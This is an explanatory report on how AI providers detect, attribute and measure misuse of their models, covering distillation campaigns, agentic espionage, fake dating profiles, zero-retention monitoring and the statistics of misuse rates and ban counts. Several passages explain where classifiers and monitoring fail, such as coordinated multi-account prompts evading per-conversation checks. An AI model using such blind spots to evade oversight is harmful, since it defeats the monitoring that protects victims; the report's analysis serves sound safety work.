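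OpenAI is more confident about which country an operation came from than about who ran it. It judged where the accounts came from partly by the language of the prompts, which is weak evidence on its own, since millions of Russian speakers live outside Russia. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found signs of a link between the Latin American operation and a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence networks, but did not firmly attribute the operation. OpenAI did not name anyone behind the Iranian operation.

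When the model acts as an agent, the logs can contain the attack itself. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude for espionage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Claude carried out parts of the intrusions, so investigators could see what it had done as well as what the operator had planned. Based on the targets and methods, Anthropic considers the case consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

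Investigators used to treat technical skill as another clue to who was behind an attack. Anthropic says this no longer works, because AI lets individuals run operations that once needed a skilled team. Even in agents' logs, some evidence is only what criminals say about themselves. For example, one group claimed it could control electric car chargers in people's homes, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

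### Distillation by networks of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

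A classifier that examines one conversation at a time is unlikely to detect misuse coordinated across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any analyst might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

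Anthropic identified the developers mainly from data about the requests, not from their text. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It also found further evidence for each developer:

- **DeepSeek:** accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and metadata led to specific researchers.
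- **Moonshot:** metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax:** the timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic's September report described additional, larger campaigns. The observation periods differ, so the daily averages in the last column are easier to compare than the totals.

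| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

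Moonshot's total was almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times as high. The shorter periods may be unusually busy ones, so even the averages don't give a reliable ranking.

Anthropic has reasons to publicise these cases. It competes with the developers and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Outsiders can't inspect the metadata, but Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that OpenAI and Google had also disclosed distillation by Chinese companies. This makes it more likely that the practice is real and widespread, although it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts.

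Anthropic also reports that, over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Most of the accounts that sent the requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. An economic study of Claude's API traffic that included these requests could therefore place Moonshot's customers in the wrong countries.

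### What a provider cannot see

A log contains what someone asked for, but often not why. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers or to weapons. Both described largely medical goals and worked within state research programmes. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it targets known biological weapons. The company eventually banned the accounts for using Claude from a region where it isn't available, not for trying to build a weapon.

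Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell good intentions from bad in such technical work, and that providers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have vetted. Vetting adds information that the conversation lacks, such as the user's employer, but a vetted scientist can still have harmful plans or work for a state that has them.

A model can also be used in a deception that it cannot detect. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 real people chatted with them. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange showed that the studio was lying to its customers or charging them to continue.

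The studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for paid human workers and to make profile images, so no provider had a complete record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that similarly used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Providers can partly make up for incomplete records by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did in the dating case, but one of them has to notice something first.

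### Customers whose data is not stored

Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for business customers with zero data retention contracts. But a stored score can't be clustered by topic, and an investigator can't reread the conversation behind it, so misuse that develops over many sessions is especially hard to find.

In June 2026, Anthropic changed its retention rules for these customers, and it began to require 30 days of storage with Claude Fable 5. Many companies in regulated industries objected. Anthropic responded in September with Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS):

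- The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
- Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords.
- Alerts go to the customer, whose own staff can investigate. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

EFS suits a bank worried about a criminal using an employee's stolen login, because the bank wants to stop the abuse and knows what its employees normally do. It is less reassuring if the customer is the abuser or ignores the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to provide the staff to review the alerts.

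A campaign spread across several customers could also be harder to recognise if each customer sees only its own alerts. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether it will combine signals from different customers. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without storage, so Anthropic has accepted a temporary gap in its monitoring. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

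### The surveillance objection

Critics could object that a system for searching millions of private conversations is a surveillance tool, whatever its purpose. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and crimes, and some may stop if they think a company is watching. A government might also demand access to the system, or the company's future managers might use it to search for union organisers instead of spammers.

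Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse a system like Clio and that its existence could damage users' trust. They reply that Anthropic restricts who can see the results, limits the data it collects and has described the system publicly. They also consulted civil society groups, some of which raised concerns about government access. They argue that the underlying techniques already existed, so refusing to build Clio would not have prevented anyone from using them.

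That reply is stronger for economic studies than for safety searches, which run without the thresholds and the audit. The remaining protections are mostly internal rules, which outsiders can't verify and the company can change. In 2024, for example, Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of geographical analysis among Clio's protections, but Anthropic has since published studies that compare how people use Claude in different countries.

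The September threat report contains evidence for both sides. The espionage and extortion had victims, and Anthropic could not have investigated them properly without looking at conversations. But Anthropic also described information from people who did not know they were using Claude, because Chinese companies had forwarded their requests to it. These people included an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company and someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic writes that providers will gain knowledge of threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". Governments will presumably want that knowledge, and some will use it against people who are not criminals.

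The case for a search depends on how serious the harm is and how many innocent people the search covers. Tracing coordinated accounts that are breaking into companies is easy to justify. Searching conversations about US politics is harder to justify, because it covers many people who are only trying to understand an election, and the 2024 search mostly led Anthropic to remove ordinary campaigning.

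Providers could make their safety searches easier to trust by publishing how often they gave information to governments, how many conversations their staff read, and how many of those were harmless. They could also let an outside auditor examine the searches. Imperial College London's test covered only research clusters that Anthropic was preparing to publish.

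## Estimating how common misuse is and whether it is growing

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are abusive, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. It raises 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. Treating every flag as a case of misuse would overstate misuse about a hundredfold. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 harmless conversations, more than half of its flags would be wrong.

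The formula for correcting classifier errors gives usable estimates for common categories such as work, but not for misuse, which is rare, because it requires knowing the classifier's error rate more precisely than anyone measures it. If the classifier correctly ignores 99.01% of innocent conversations instead of 99%, the corrected estimate rises from 100 abusive conversations to about 210. At 98.99%, the estimate falls below zero.

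### Reading a sample by hand

A better method is to have people read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations:

estimated abuse = (abusive share of flagged sample × number flagged) + (abusive share of unflagged sample × number unflagged)

Reviewers can estimate how many of the flagged conversations are abusive by reading a sample. If they read 1,000 of the 10,089 and found nine abusive ones, they would estimate about 91 in total, with a 95% range of roughly 40 to 170. Reading all 10,089 would remove that uncertainty.

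The other 989,911 conversations include the ten abusive ones that the classifier missed, but a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them will almost certainly find none. When a random sample of n conversations contains no abuse, the true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, because at that share a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time.

| Unflagged conversations read, none abusive | Most abuse the classifier could have missed | Most abuse in total |
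|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 2,970 | About 3,060 |
| 10,000 | About 300 | About 390 |
| 100,000 | About 30 | About 120 |

After reading 1,000 conversations, the company couldn't tell whether its classifier catches nearly all abuse or only 3% of it. After reading 100,000, it would know much more. Reviewers would find one abusive conversation on average in a sample that size, and finding one would raise the upper limit on missed abuse from 30 to about 47.

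One person would need about 42 working weeks to read 100,000 conversations at a minute each, and would spend nearly all of that time reading the private chats of people who had done nothing wrong. If reviewers wrongly judge one innocent conversation in 10,000 to be abusive, they will also report about ten false cases along with the one real case in the sample, so a second person should check every case they find.

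A company can reduce how many conversations people have to read by sampling more heavily from those the classifier almost flagged, then weighting the results to match the actual mix of conversations. It could also have another model read everything and ask people to check only what that model selects. Both methods work only if some model rates the missed abuse as at least slightly suspicious.

### The 2026 election analysis

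Published misuse rates are rare, but Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives one. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. About 0.01% included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% included requests that broke Anthropic's election rules.

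How many conversations 0.002% represents depends on what the 250,000 were. The table compares three possibilities.

| If the 250,000 were | Rule-breaking conversations | 95% range | Range as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of US conversations | 5 | 2 to 12 | 0.0006% to 0.005% |
| A worldwide sample, a quarter of it from the US | 1 | 0 to 6 | 0.00004% to 0.009% |
| The political conversations among about 4.3 million from the US | 87 | 70 to 107 | 0.0016% to 0.0025% |

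On the first and simplest reading, if the labels are right, at most about one US conversation in 20,000 broke the election rules that week. This is good evidence that openly rule-breaking requests were rare among Claude's American users.

The ranges account only for random sampling error. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.002% of innocent conversations would produce five cases even if there were no misuse, while one that missed half of the misuse would halve the estimate. Some of the five cases could also come from journalists or researchers testing Claude's safeguards. Anthropic considers it impractical for anyone to skew one of its studies by planting conversations, but a category this small would be easier to skew. If the company sampled one conversation in 100, 500 fake requests would add about five cases and double the estimate.

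The figure is also weak evidence about organised campaigns. Operators who connect from Russia or Iran don't appear in US conversations unless they disguise their location, and Claude.ai's logs exclude work done through the API. A campaign's requests can also look like ordinary marketing.

How common misuse looks also depends on which conversations it is measured against. Rule-breaking election requests made up 0.002% of all conversations, but about one in 255 of the conversations about elections, which were 0.51% of the total. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, around ten times the October share, and that misuse "remained rare". If one in 255 election conversations still broke the rules, the share of all conversations that did so would have risen tenfold, to about 0.02%, even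 though people discussing the election were no more likely to break them than before.

Samples of this size can't reveal a trend either. If one sample of 250,000 conversations contained five cases and the next contained ten, chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic would need about 1.2 million conversations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 0.002%.

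### Why counts of bans mislead

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. The totals below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of Anthropic's Transparency Hub.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
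| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

More users, better detection and offenders who open new accounts after each ban could all have contributed to the rise. The grounds for a ban may also have changed. In 2025, Anthropic described these as bans for breaking its usage policy. The 2026 editions also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so the total could include both fraudsters and people who used Claude harmlessly in an unsupported country.

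Some of the additional bans were probably mistakes, since a larger share of appeals succeeded. If 11% of all bans in early 2026 were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Anthropic may also have become more lenient toward appeals.

Reports of child sexual abuse material show how hard it is to separate these causes. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such reports. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports. In early 2025 the company detected this material by comparing uploads with known images. It has since added a classifier for previously unknown material, but in early 2026 that classifier accounted for only 2,018 of the reports, while matches with known images accounted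 for 12,614. Better detection of new material therefore explains little of the rise. The counts don't show how much of the rest came from growth in users and their uploads, and how much from more offending per user.

Staffing also affects what a company finds. OpenAI assigns human investigators to look for particular harms, such as activity that could be used for scams, on particular services. If it doubled the number of people looking for scams, it would presumably find more scams even if scammers were no more active.

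OpenAI warns in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that its figures may not be comparable between periods. If OpenAI removes a piece of content and closes the account behind it, it reports two actions. It also counts warnings to users as suspensions of service.

### Why published cases mislead

In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) writes that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations described. Because companies choose which cases to describe, the same may not be true of misuse in general.

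A larger collection has the same problem. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their actions carry more risk.

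The 832 accounts can't establish the first claim, because Guru and colleagues selected them for having enough detail to analyse. The second claim is plausible, but selection could produce the same result. Suppose there were 1,000 low-risk attackers and 500 higher-risk ones in each half of the year. If investigators documented 20% of both groups in the first half, a third of the documented accounts would be higher-risk. If they concentrated on serious cases in the second half, and documented 10% of the low-risk attackers and 26% of the higher-risk ones, that share would rise to 57%, even though the number of attackers in each group hadn't changed.

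Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also report that attackers made more requests to identify accounts inside a compromised network and fewer for phishing. This shift supports their interpretation, but the requests come from the same selected accounts. Verizon's annual report on data breaches includes some of the results but adds no independent evidence for them.

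### What regulators require

No AI provider or regulator appears to publish regular misuse rates with error ranges. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts, such as 126,597 child safety reports in the first half of 2026. That is about eight times Anthropic's figure, but OpenAI has many more users, so the comparison doesn't show which service has the higher rate of abuse.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to requiring the necessary information. Its reporting templates ask companies about the precision and recall of their automated moderation. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Together with the number of flags, they give the total:

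total abuse = flags × precision ÷ recall

In the opening example, that is 10,089 × 0.0089 ÷ 0.9, or about 100. But a company can't know its recall without using the large unflagged sample to estimate how much misuse it missed.

The reports also leave out much of what people do with AI. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law.

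Scrutiny of ChatGPT will soon increase. The European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules. Services with this designation must have an external audit every year, as the accounting firm KPMG notes. The audits assess compliance with the law and don't estimate how common misuse is. But an auditor who checked OpenAI's recall in detecting misuse would need much of the evidence required for such an estimate.

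### Testing for real growth

To find out whether misuse is growing, a company should start by running the same classifier, with the same model and instructions, on random samples of conversations from an earlier and a later period. It has to save the earlier sample before it deletes that period's ordinary conversations.

Offenders may learn to avoid a classifier that never changes. Suppose misuse doubles from 100 to 200 conversations per million while the classifier's sensitivity falls from 90% to 40%. The classifier would correctly flag 90 conversations per million in the first period and 80 in the second, so misuse would appear to have fallen. The company therefore needs people to read unflagged conversations from both periods too.

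Both samples should cover the same products, countries and types of account. They should include the API, because fraudsters can move there from the chat app just as programmers moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code.

Rates per account are also necessary. If a service grows from 10 million to 20 million accounts and abusive accounts rise from 1,000 to 1,500, the count rises by half but the rate falls by a quarter. The count is a better measure of the burden on victims, but the rate is needed to tell whether users have become more likely to abuse the service. Both can mislead when one offender controls many accounts. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to three Chinese developers could count as 24,000 offenders or as three, so investigators should also count the people or organisations behind the accounts.

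Companies would need to compare results using the same definitions. When one provider tightens its controls, some offenders will move to a competitor, and each company will then see a trend that doesn't exist across the industry. Even a combined figure would miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider keeps logs.

Records from outside the AI industry, such as fraud reports to police and banks, don't depend on any provider's classifier. They are incomplete, because many victims never report a fraud and few know whether the fraudster used AI. Fraud can also rise for reasons unrelated to chatbots. But if conversations about fake invoices, measured with a fixed method, increased at several providers and banks then recorded more invoice fraud, growth in misuse would be a much better explanation than improved detection.

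### Frequency and harm

Even an accurate count gives equal weight to a spam message and an attack on a power company. Suppose 10,000 cases of spam in one year cause $10 of damage each, and one attack on a power company causes $5 million. The next year there are 5,000 cases of spam and two such attacks. The number of cases has roughly halved, but the damage has almost doubled, from $5.1 million to $10.05 million.

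Guru and colleagues tried to account for severity by scoring each user account from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the attacker, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying the ratings would have given a zero to anyone who wrote working malware but had no known victim. The scores are meant to show which accounts deserve the most attention, not to predict whether an attack will succeed.

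Some of the less common activities were linked to higher risk. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a compromised network, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The highest-scoring attacker, whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) notes that this attacker used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk accounts. The operation stood out because Claude carried out much of it by itself.

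That attacker scored 100, roughly twice the average, but presumably did far more than twice the average amount of harm. A scale that stops at 100 can rank cases, but adding up the scores wouldn't measure total damage. To measure that, investigators would need to trace cases to their victims and record the money lost, systems disrupted or data stolen. They would also need to separate requests that the model refused from those it helped with, since a rise in refused requests may do no harm.

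Random samples are also poor at finding the worst cases. If one conversation in 100 million is part of a catastrophic attack, a sample of 250,000 has only a 0.25% chance of including it. Targeted investigations are much more likely to find such a case, but they can't be used to estimate how many others were missed.
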